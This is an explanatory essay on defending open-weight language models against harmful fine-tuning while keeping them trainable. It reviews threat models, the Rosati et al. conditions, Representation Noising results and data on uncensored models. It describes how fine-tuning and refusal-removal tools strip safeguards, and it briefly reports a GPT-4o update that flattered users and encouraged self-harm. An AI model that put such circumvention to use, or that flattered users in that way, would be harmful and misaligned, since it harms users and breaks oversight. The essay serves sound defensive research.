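# Keeping open-weight models trainable while defending them against harmful fine-tuning

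## What can happen to an open-weight model after release?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone who downloads it can train it further, which can remove the refusals. Since 2023, researchers have looked for defences that developers can build into a model before release to make harmful training fail or require too many resources. But people also want open weights so that they can train them for harmless purposes, and a defence may block that training too. It remains an open question whether a defence has to leave harmless training possible, and whether any defence can do so and still withstand harmful training.

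### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A developer starts with more or less random values, and a training program adjusts them using a vast amount of text. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. Anyone who downloads the finished weights gets the result without paying for the training.

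Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Each example pairs an input with the answer that the trainer wants. A single number, the loss, measures how badly the model does on these examples. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer, added up over all examples. If the model gives the next word of that answer a probability of 1%, the word adds about 4.6 to the loss. At 90%, it adds about 0.1. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the full formula.

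Training lowers the loss in many small moves. At each step the program computes the gradient, which records for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then shifts all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient. The learning rate η scales the change at each step. The model hardly learns anything if η is very low, and it loses abilities it had before if η is very high. Each step normally uses only a few examples. One pass through a dataset of 300 examples, taken four at a time, is 75 steps.

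Fine-tuning datasets can be tiny compared with the original training data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for its paying customers, gives a minimum of 10 examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the trainer needs enough memory for the whole model plus the extra values used in training, and ends up with a new file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and storage because it freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. In GPT-3, for example, a weight matrix W with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns holds about 151 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B with 12,288 rows and 4 columns and A with 4 rows and 12,288 columns, and trains only those two, which together hold fewer than 100,000 numbers. For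 GPT-3, this cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In the paper's tests, the adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning. The trainer can also add the product BA into W after training, which leaves an ordinary model with no visible adapter. A developer who wants to defend a model therefore has to account for both kinds of training.

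People mostly use these tools for ordinary purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions adapting models for legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages that large developers neglect.

### Why a developer cannot take the weights back

A company that keeps its weights private lets customers' software send requests to the model on its servers through an API. The company can watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.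 Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

Repairs have the same problem because a corrected version helps only where downstream users choose to install it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their account has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. They also stress that developers cannot observe how people use the weights or trace a particular misuse to its source. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs are no substitute, since a user who runs the model at home can leave them out.

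The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, chiefly the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed most refusals from Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less. Other groups reported similar removals that year, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) later described these removals as far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public.

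People outside the laboratories were already removing safeguards from open-weight models. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face for the word "uncensored" and found 267 models, as they report in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They warn against reading too much into the number, since people use such models for fiction and role-play, and they found none openly trained for fraud. By 2026, Casper and colleagues reported thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They add that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

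### The threat model

The same paper by Rosati and colleagues sets out a threat model for defences. This is the computer security term for a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what means they have.

Rosati and colleagues consider an attacker who starts from a model that refuses harmful requests and has a dataset of prompts paired with harmful answers. The defender decides what counts as harmful. They assume that the attacker has enough data to get meaningful results, so a defence cannot rely on a shortage of examples. The attacker fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and can keep whichever version produced during training works best. The attacker can run only a limited number of training steps, which may be large but is too small to train a capable model from scratch. Someone who could do that would not need the protected model (a model to which the developer applied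 a defence before release), and Rosati and colleagues leave such attackers to controls on computing power.

Attackers have the weights on their own machines, so they can do anything to the model that their budget allows. They can change its architecture, the loss or the way it generates text, and they don't need to hide any of it. The defender can act only before release, without knowing which data or training method an attacker will use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes more generally that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

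Fine-tuning through a company's API is much easier to defend. The customer uploads a dataset, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the weights never leave. The company can screen the data before training and test the model afterwards. Microsoft does both automatically in its hosted service and refuses to deploy a fine-tuned model whose outputs score too high for violence, hate or other listed harms. A company can also close the service. According to a notice that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI is closing its service and will allow no new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Screening data is not complete protection, because harmless datasets can also weaken refusals, but a company that finds a problem late can still withdraw the model.

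The threat model has gaps, most of which Rosati and colleagues point out. It covers supervised fine-tuning (training on inputs paired with desired answers), but not reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores or preferences, or direct editing of the weights. Several of the altered models they found on Hugging Face were made in ways the threat model does not cover, so a defence that passes every test within it could still fail against methods already in use.

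Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes serious computing power and skill, which keeps the risk among well-resourced actors. But they also note that one person can alter a model and pass the copy to everyone else. So a defence should be measured against the budget of the best-equipped person who is willing to share an altered model. A defence that is too expensive for the average user to remove may protect against very little once a single group has removed it and shared the result.

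### Four conditions for a defence

Rosati and colleagues propose four conditions by which to judge a defence: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability.

Resistance is how far the defence prevents or delays harmful fine-tuning. The strong form is an inequality:

$$f\big(M^{*}_{\theta[t]},\, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every step } t$$

M* is the protected model, and θ[t] is its weights after t steps of harmful fine-tuning. D_harmful is the kind of data the attacker trains on, and f is a measure of how harmful the model's answers are, such as a toxic-text detector's score. The defender sets φ, the highest acceptable value of f. Strong resistance means that f never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains.

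Rosati and colleagues recommend setting φ to the harmfulness of the original, safety-trained model before any attack. They also discuss a laxer standard, under which a protected model only has to be less harmful than an unprotected one after the same attack. They accept this standard as a research goal for hard datasets but would not call meeting it a defence.

A model with weak resistance can still cross the threshold, but only after many fine-tuning steps, ideally more than the attacker can pay for. This is the realistic target. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous. A claim that a model "resists" therefore means little unless readers know how many steps the testers trained for and how hard they tried. Rosati and colleagues want tests that use large datasets and a range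 of learning rates, from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it.

Stability means that the protected model performs harmless tasks about as well as before the defence. The comparison takes place at step zero, before anyone has fine-tuned either version:

$$g\big(M_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big) \approx g\big(M^{*}_{\theta[0]},\, D_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here M is the model without the defence, D_ref is a reference dataset and g is a measure of ability. Rosati and colleagues suggest using standard benchmarks for g, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They also suggest checking that the defence has not made the model easier to trick with cleverly worded prompts.

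Generalization means that resistance holds for harmful data the defender never saw. This matters because defenders will almost never have the attacker's own examples. In the easiest test, both sides use different examples from the same domain, such as toxic comments. In a harder test, the defender leaves out one category of harmful questions, such as those about animal abuse, and the attack uses that category. In the hardest, the defender prepares the model with toxic comments and the attacker trains it to answer dangerous questions. Rosati and colleagues consider it an open question how much protection across domains one can reasonably expect.

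Trainability, which they list as optional, means the protected model learns harmless tasks about as well as the unprotected one, and in about as many steps.

Resistance alone would be easy to achieve. A developer could replace every weight with a random number and publish the file. The model would produce gibberish, which no detector of harmful answers would flag. To make it dangerous, an attacker would have to train it from scratch, which the threat model already rules out. The file would therefore resist every attack within the budget, and its resistance would generalize because it would apply equally to all harmful data. The stability condition excludes this defense because the model would be useless.

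Stability does not rule out everything of this kind, since it concerns only the model as released. Rosati and colleagues ran a small demonstration on Llama-2-7b-Chat with a simple defence, which trains the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers. At release, the protected model had kept its performance on ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on 300 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate its answers on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. After 75 steps the rating was 1.22, the same as the original model's before any attack. But the rating was low because the model could no longer write coherently. Before the attack it politely declined to explain how to clog someone's toilet, and after 50 steps it produced meaningless strings of small words.

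Rosati and colleagues do not offer this as a serious defence. Seventy-five steps is a short attack, and the protection failed when they raised the learning rate. The protected model also failed to learn a harmless task when they fine-tuned it to turn sentences about video games into structured records.

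## Would blocking all training push people to undo the defence?

A company that wanted to train the protected model from that demonstration to produce structured records would have had to pick another model or remove the defence. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues predict that honest users will face strong pressure to remove it. How serious that is depends on how many people need to train open models and how much damage a few of them could do.

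### What people train open models for

Fine-tuning often brings a small, cheap model close to the performance of a leading one on a narrow task, according to Hugging Face (2026). People use models with a few hundred million parameters to search, tag and process documents. Governments can fine-tune a model on local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware. Scientists use open models for protein folding and drug discovery.

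Neglected languages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as one use, are a weaker example than they sound. Some people do train models for small languages, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that fine-tuned versions usually list fewer languages than the models they came from, and that the drift is overwhelmingly towards English.

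Nobody knows how many people fine-tune open models, since they don't have to publish the results, but public uploads give a rough idea. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August the narrower count had reached 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

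However, many derivatives are quantized copies, which involve no training. They store each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Laufer and colleagues mapped the 146 descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, including 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned versions. Two of the fine-tuned versions gave rise to the other 128 descendants. If IBM had blocked training, people could still have run and compressed the model, but most of these descendants would not exist.

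Other uses of open models need no change to the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists reasons people choose open models, including auditing, modification, data privacy, control and cost. Of these, only modification can require training. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers can do so with a model that nobody can train. A researcher can study the internal signals that precede a refusal. Users can also change a model's answers by putting instructions, examples and reference documents in the prompt. A defence that blocked all training would therefore disappoint only some users of open models, though nobody has established what share.

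### Why trainability is optional but desirable

Rosati and colleagues list trainability as optional because a defence that blocks all training also blocks harmful training. They still recommend it, partly because training has great commercial and research value. They also recommend it because they expect that, without it, people with no ill intent would undo defences "simply due to wanting to perform harmless training".

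Developers could come under pressure too. If enough customers ask for a model they can train, a developer may release unprotected weights alongside the protected ones, and anyone can then download the unprotected version.

Either way, the harm would spread beyond the honest users. An unlocked copy, meaning a copy of the protected model with the defence removed, may still refuse harmful requests as the original did. But it no longer resists training, so a malicious user who downloads it can remove the refusals as easily as from any ordinary open model. The person who unlocked it may not have meant to share an unlocked model. Someone who breaks the defence, trains the model to sort insurance claims and uploads the result has probably given everyone else a version they can retrain.

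Users have a third option: switching to another open model. They have switched readily in the past. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked new fine-tunes and adaptations on Hugging Face, excluding copies repackaged for home computers. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

The models differed less in quality than these swings suggest. On two public leaderboards, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and still led in January 2026, but by a smaller margin than in downloads. Lambert and Brand conclude that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. This is only indirect evidence, because the trainers who left Llama were not escaping a training block. Still, if a modest gain in quality can lead so many trainers to switch models, losing the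 ability to train at all probably would too.

Users who switch to another model have no reason to break the defence on the one they left. But switching also gives the developer a commercial reason to drop the defence, since most of the people who build on its models may go to a competitor that has none. The defence could then remain unbroken but make little difference, because few people would be using the protected model.

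### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 honest users want to train a model whose defence blocks all training. Of these, 5% try to remove the defence, 10% of those succeed, and 10% of the successful users publish the result. On average, there are 500 attempts, 50 successes and 5 published copies, so each user has a 0.05% chance of publishing an unlocked copy.

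The probability that at least one copy appears is one minus the probability that nobody publishes any:

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Here n is the number of users and p is each user's chance of publishing. With n = 10,000 and p = 0.0005, P is 99.3%.

If the developer instead uses a selective defence, meant to hinder only harmful fine-tuning, and it satisfies 95% of the honest users, P falls to 22.1%. The remaining 500, who might include researchers who need to train on harmful data, still have a reason to break it.

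Malicious users want to do what both defences are meant to prevent, so they keep trying to undo either one. If there are 100 of them and each has a 1% chance of publishing an unlocked copy, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63.4%, even if no honest user publishes one. The table combines malicious and honest users and varies their chances of publishing a copy.

| Who might publish an unlocked copy | Defence blocks all training | Selective defence |
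|---|---|---|
| Honest users, 0.05% each | 99.3% | 22.1% |
| Honest users, 0.005% each | 39.3% | 2.5% |
| Honest users, 0.05% each, and 100 malicious users, 1% each | 99.8% | 71.5% |
| Honest users, 0.05% each, and 100 malicious users, 5% each | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Everyone can use a single public copy with the defence removed, so the defence can fail even when nearly all users leave it alone. In the first row, about 9,995 of the 10,000 users publish nothing. Keeping the model trainable helps a great deal in that case because it removes the motive of most people who might publish a copy. It helps much less once malicious users are skilled. If each has a 5% chance of producing a copy, at least one of them almost certainly will, whether or not honest users do.

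The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but people share methods, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds a method that works, in which case each honest user has a 0.1% chance of publishing a copy, and a 50% chance that nobody ever does. Each honest user's average chance is still 0.05%. But with honest users alone, the probability that at least one copy is published is now 50.0% if the defence blocks all training and 19.7% if it is selective. Keeping the model trainable still helps, but it lowers the probability by 30 percentage points instead of 77.

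Something like this has happened with the removal of refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) studies models whose makers have deliberately removed their refusals. For 22 months, people published about 89 new ones a month. In late 2025, a free tool reduced removing refusals to a single command, and over the next four and a half months people published about 338 a month. The number of people or groups producing such models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. A similar tool for removing training blocks would raise every user's chance of success at once.

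The example also assumes that both defences are equally hard to remove. If a selective defence is easier to break because it leaves the model open to some training, malicious users will succeed more often than the example assumes, and the selective column looks too favourable.

### What the modified models show

Data on modified models can test parts of this argument. In a February 2024 search of Hugging Face, Rosati and colleagues found 267 models under "uncensored", 43 under "toxic", 29 under "NSFW" and 21 each under "evil" and "lewd". They took this as a sign of strong demand for harmful models, but noted that people had made some of them for research and that communities define harm differently.

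Later counts are much larger. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The rate of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025. 10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. The two studies used different methods and periods, so their totals can't be compared directly. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the search results, with no human check, and did not measure how often it was wrong.

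The copies support one step of the argument, that a single public release can serve everyone. Other people repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, usually into quantized formats that run on home computers. Hugging Face removed one account that had published 936 such copies, but 10a Labs reports that the models persist in copies elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of all the repackaged copies. One of them has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, and uncensored models are incidental to its work.

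An honest user's unlocked model could spread through the same channels even if nobody meant to help malicious users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage large developers' models for everyone else.

The same data are much weaker evidence that honest users would break a training block, because demand for uncensored models differs from demand for training. Someone who wants a model to write violent fiction wants fewer refusals, and a selective defence that works as intended will frustrate them about as much as a total block. Someone who wants a model to sort insurance claims needs training and may never run into a refusal. Keeping the model trainable removes only the second person's motive to break the defence. The people who made thousands of uncensored models were mostly like the first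 person, so we can't infer much from their behaviour about how many people like the second would bother to break a defence.

Many of them may have had lawful purposes, too. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for hacking or fraud, and the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The most common type was a general-purpose chatbot, at 37%. The study does not establish what people did with the applications.

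The invented example leaves out this group, which could change the result. Suppose 1,000 people want the refusals gone for lawful reasons, such as fiction or security testing, and each has a 0.5% chance of publishing an unlocked copy. A selective defence does not satisfy them. With the honest users at 0.05% and the malicious users at 1%, adding this group raises the probability of a copy under the selective defence from 71.5% to 99.8%. Keeping the model trainable then makes almost no difference to whether a copy appears. Advocates of trainability therefore need to show that honest trainers make up a large part of the people willing and able to break the defence, not just that they are numerous.

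Another kind of evidence is how people treat legal restrictions. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 models with those of the models they came from and found that 15% had changed. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones, in some cases apparently against the original terms. So a sizeable minority of people who modify models do not pass on the restrictions they received. Some of this may be carelessness, because about 30% of derivative models have automatically generated documentation. Removing a technical defence also takes more skill than writing a different licence on a web page.

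Mobile phones offer a better precedent for how honest users behave. American operators used to sell phones locked to their own networks, and many owners unlocked them just to use another operator. In 2013, the legal exemption that allowed unlocking expired for newly bought phones. More than 100,000 people signed a petition asking the White House to make unlocking legal again, and in 2014 Congress passed a law that did so.

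Unlocking a model has worse consequences than unlocking a phone, because one unlocked model can serve every later user, while unlocking a phone affects only that phone. But model users have less motive to unlock, because they can download a competitor's model for free, whereas phone owners had already paid for their phones and would have had to pay again to replace them.

None of this tests the prediction directly. The families that appear most often among the uncensored models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, are all trainable, and no major developer appears to have released an open-weight model that blocks all training. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), technical safeguards for open-weight models were still immature. So nobody has yet seen how a large population of honest users responds to a popular model they can't train.

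### Is an untrainable model still worth releasing?

Critics of these defences can point out that unprotected models are already available. A malicious user can fine-tune one of those instead, so the defence only guards capabilities that the unprotected models lack. The availability of these models also weakens the argument that blocking all training would push users to undo the defence, since an honest user with a good alternative will probably use it.

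But both points become weaker as the protected model becomes more capable than the alternatives, or if every leading developer adopts the same defence. Honest users then have no comparable model to switch to, and the pressure to undo the defence is greatest when the defence matters most.

A defence might still be worth having even if it stops only people without much skill. How long it stops them depends on how soon somebody skilled makes an unlocked copy easy to use. Most people who build on an uncensored model never have to remove refusals themselves. 10a Labs found that growth in applications built on these models followed ease of installation more closely than the number of models. Of the applications it studied, 43% mentioned Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

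Delaying training has some value even if people eventually undo the defence. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a block held for several months, many of the honest users who wanted to train the model would have moved on to a newer one, so there would be less pressure to undo the defence. A malicious user may be more willing to use an older model, but the delay would have given the developer time to learn what people do with the model and other institutions time to prepare.

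If researchers required every defence to keep the model trainable, they might also discard the most resistant defences before anyone had tested them properly. Unlike a selective defence, one that blocks all training does not have to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning in advance. That risk is a good reason to keep trainability optional in research, even if most developers would want it in a product.

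The choice also depends on what the developer would do otherwise. An untrainable model is less useful than an ordinary open release because many people train the models they download, but they can still run it privately, inspect it and compress it, which they could not do if it were never released. A developer who considers a model too dangerous to release in trainable form might reasonably accept the loss of training if the block lasts long enough to matter. Blocking training on a less dangerous model would prevent less harm, while honest users would lose just as much.

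## How can trainability be measured?

A developer who promises that customers can still train a protected model should be able to show it before release. The basic test is to fine-tune the protected model and the unprotected one on the same harmless task and compare the results. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* puts this comparison in a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\, g\big(M^{*}_{\theta[t_1]},\, D_{\text{ok}}\big) \approx \min_{\theta}\, g\big(M_{\theta[t_2]},\, D_{\text{ok}}\big), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

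As before, M* is the protected model and M the unprotected one. D_ok is a harmless dataset, and ε is a small tolerance that the tester chooses. In words, the protected model does about as well on the harmless task after t₁ steps as the unprotected model does after t₂ steps, and t₁ and t₂ differ by at most ε.

The formula takes a minimum, which makes sense only if lower values of g are better, so g is best read here as the loss. In the stability condition, by contrast, higher values of g are better. A tester who prefers to use a score would take the maximum instead.

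Testers still have to decide how close "about as well" must be. They also have to choose ε, the tolerance, which is a fixed number of steps. This is awkward because a delay of 100 steps would more than double a training run of 75 steps but hardly matter in one of 8,000. The ratio t₁/t₂ would be easier to compare across tasks and with weak resistance, which counts the steps that harmful fine-tuning takes. If a defence made harmful training 50 times slower, many customers could accept harmless training being twice as slow, but few would accept it being 50 times slower too.

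Strictly, the condition applies to every harmless dataset, so no set of tests can prove that a model meets it. Tests can only show that the protected model learns the tasks they include, and some tasks are much more informative than others.

### Why the model has to start out weak

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing on tasks that models do badly without training and much better with it. A task's headroom is the gap between a model's score before training and the score it can reach with training.

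Suppose, to invent an example, that training lifts the unprotected model from 20 to 60 points on some task and the protected model from 20 to 58. The share of the gain that survives the defence is:

$$R = \frac{s^{*}_{\text{after}} - s^{*}_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}} = \frac{58 - 20}{60 - 20} = 95\%$$

Here s is the unprotected model's score and s* is the protected model's.

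Suppose both models start at 90 on a task and training can lift the unprotected one to 92. A protected model that learns nothing stays at 90, so its R is zero, but it finishes only 2 points behind. If the test has 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.8 points. A tester could easily attribute the gap to chance and conclude that the defence had done no damage.

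On the first task, the same total loss of trainability would leave an obvious gap of 40 points. Even on this task, 500 questions are too few to tell a score of 58 from one of 60, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. Headroom makes large losses easy to see, but to detect small ones, a tester also needs a longer test or several training runs.

### Turning sentences into records

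For tasks with enough headroom, the same paper recommends GEM, a collection of text-generation datasets from 2021. Most of the GEM datasets in these tests pair a structured record with a sentence that expresses it, and their makers meant them for teaching models to write the sentence. For trainability tests, researchers run them backwards: the model reads the sentence and has to produce the record. One example describes a pub near a café, with its star rating and prices. The correct answer begins:

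`name[The Vaults], eatType[pub], priceRange[more than £30]`

A model that has never seen this notation can't guess the field names, so it starts with a low score.

The score is usually ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that the model's answer shares with the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer has 10 words and the model writes 12, of which 8 match. The model's answer then contains 80% of the correct words, and 67% of its own words match. A common version of ROUGE-1 combines these two percentages into one number from 0 to 1, here 0.73.

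ROUGE-1 is quick to compute and needs no human judge, but it doesn't account for word order. For example, if the correct record lists a game as unavailable on the online shop Steam and available for Linux, a model that swaps the "yes" and the "no" gets both facts wrong but still scores 1, because its record contains the same words.

The starting score also depends on the details of the test. Llama-2-7b-chat began at 0.1 on ViGGO, the GEM dataset about video games, in the small demonstration with 300 training examples, but at 0.19 in a larger test later that year. The test sets differed in size, and small changes in prompting can also matter. Testers should therefore measure both models' starting scores themselves instead of taking them from another paper.

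### Which tasks are still hard in 2026?

Both of those tests used a model from 2023, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning could still raise the GEM scores of 2026's open-weight models. A newer model can't guess undocumented field names any better than an old one, so its score may still be low if the prompt contains only the sentence. But it may need only a few examples in the prompt to learn the notation and produce good records, in which case a user would have no reason to train it.

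For such a user, the relevant headroom is the gap between the best results from prompting and from training, so it may make sense to give the model some worked examples before measuring its starting score. On many GEM tasks, the gap may then be small.

Some tasks seem likely to leave room for improvement through fine-tuning even as models get better. One is sorting documents by a company's own rules when those rules exist only in thousands of past decisions, too many to fit in a prompt. Another is translation into a language with very little text online. A tester could also invent a notation or a small artificial language, which no developer could have included in the original training data. These are guesses, though, and a task that one model fails may be easy for the next. The safest procedure is to train the unprotected model first and discard any task on which it gains little.

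### Representation Noising

The first full application of the four conditions came from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. Their defence targets a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. They argue that ordinary safety training leaves the information needed for harmful answers in these activations and merely steers the model around it, so that fine-tuning quickly recovers it. Their defence tries to remove that information before release by training the model on a loss with three parts:

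$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The first part, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary loss on harmless answers, which keeps the model useful. The second, ℓ_noise, measures how far the activations for harmful answers are from random noise, so lowering it scrambles them. The third, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training raises it. The defender sets the weights α and β. For the main experiments, the defence used 10,000 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. The defence leaves out the words that the two versions share, mainly the question, so that only the activations for the harmful answer turn into noise. The second and third parts apply to every layer. The defence stopped working when Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed, so changing the early layers is essential.

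To test trainability, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, with and without the defence, on five GEM datasets. They trained each model for one pass through the training examples at a learning rate of 0.00008. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores on separate test examples. The last column gives R, calculated from those scores as the share of the unprotected model's gain that the protected model achieved.

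| Dataset | Subject | Training examples | Unprotected model, before and after | Protected model, before and after | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | Video games | 5,100 | 0.19, 0.83 | 0.20, 0.83 | 98% |
| E2E NLG | Restaurants | 33,500 | 0.20, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.74 | 91% |
| DART | Mixed | 62,700 | 0.23, 0.53 | 0.25, 0.53 | 93% |
| CACAPO | News in Dutch and English | 15,000 | 0.18, 0.66 | 0.18, 0.67 | 102% |
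| Conversational Weather | Weather reports | 25,400 | 0.06, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.25 | 89% |

The protected model's final score matched the unprotected model's on four datasets and was 0.01 higher on the fifth. R falls below 100% in four rows only because the protected model started slightly higher. Final scores are the better comparison when starting scores differ.

On the first four datasets, scores had plenty of room to fall, so a large loss of trainability would have been obvious. The weather dataset is less informative because even the unprotected model reached only 0.25. The table is good evidence that this defence lets a model learn to turn sentences into records, but much weaker evidence that customers could train the protected model for any task they liked.

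### What a good result can hide

The table doesn't show how quickly either model learned. Rosati and colleagues used batches of eight examples, so one pass took about 640 steps on ViGGO, 4,200 on the restaurant dataset and 7,800 on DART. Suppose the unprotected model had reached its final score on the restaurant dataset after 500 steps and the protected one after 3,500. The protected model would have taken seven times as many steps, but both would have scored 0.74 at the end of the pass. The formula's condition on t₁ and t₂ is meant to detect this kind of slowdown, but final scores don't show whether the condition is met.

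The difference could also matter when comparing defences. The simpler defence in the earlier demonstration failed on ViGGO, while Representation Noising passed with 17 times as many training examples. Its better result may be due to a better defence, longer training or both. Scoring the models at regular intervals during training would help separate these explanations. A tester could then report how many steps each model needs to reach, say, 90% of the unprotected model's gain.

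Testing at a single learning rate can understate or overstate how much a defence harms trainability. For example, an unprotected model might learn well at any rate from 0.00001 to 0.0002, while a protected one learns well only near 0.00008. A test at 0.00008 would show no difference, and customers would discover the problem when their usual settings failed. If the two models learn best at different rates, a test at the unprotected model's best rate exaggerates the damage, because customers could change the rate.

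Rosati and colleagues tried at least 11 learning rates for harmful training but report harmless training at only one. A fairer test would give each model the same number of attempts, compare the models' best results, and report how wide a range of rates works for each. It would also repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as the order of the examples. Rosati and colleagues used one seed for their main results, although they found that the strength of the defence changed noticeably with the seed. It is unknown whether trainability also changes with the seed.

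Even a model that learns quickly at many learning rates may be learning little more than a format. Both papers print the same ViGGO record, for the racing game *Dirt: Showdown*. The record has 35 words if a scorer splits it at punctuation marks. Sixteen of them are the opening word "inform" and field names such as "platforms", which would be the same for any game with the same fields. The model can copy 15 of the remaining 19 from the sentence it is given, so it has to work out only four.

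Some companies only need a model to learn a template and fill it in. But a researcher who trains a model to translate into a neglected language needs it to learn vocabulary and grammar, which may depend on parts of the model that the GEM tasks barely use. A wider test would include tasks that require new facts or skills, and would score them by whether the answer is right. Even for records, checking each field would be more informative than counting shared words.

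### How close should the tasks be to the harmful ones?

GEM tasks are also very different from the training that Representation Noising is meant to block. The harmful data are questions about subjects such as violent crime and animal abuse, with answers in ordinary prose. The GEM tasks are about restaurants, video games and the weather, and their answers are records. A defence could impair training on every harmless task that resembles the harmful data and still pass this test.

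Customers may well need to train the model near that boundary. A hospital might want a model that answers questions about poisoning, a website one that recognises threats, and a publisher one that helps with crime novels. The training data for all three would resemble harmful data in subject, and the hospital's would also resemble it in form.

Rosati and colleagues provide some evidence that their defence makes a model less likely to fully answer safe questions that sound dangerous, such as one about the definition of a bomb, even before anyone fine-tunes it. Of 250 such questions, the unprotected model fully answered 88% and the protected model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which a model gives some of the answer but also objects. This test measures stability rather than trainability, and a little harmless training might repair the problem. But the result suggests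 that testers should check for lost trainability on questions like these as well as on tasks such as restaurant reviews.

The same researchers also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a harmless set of 52,002 instructions with answers, which is closer in form to the harmful questions than any GEM task. They wanted to find out whether harmless training made the models more dangerous, and they report harmfulness ratings but not how well each model learned to follow the instructions, which would have taken little extra work to measure.

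### Adapters and safety after training

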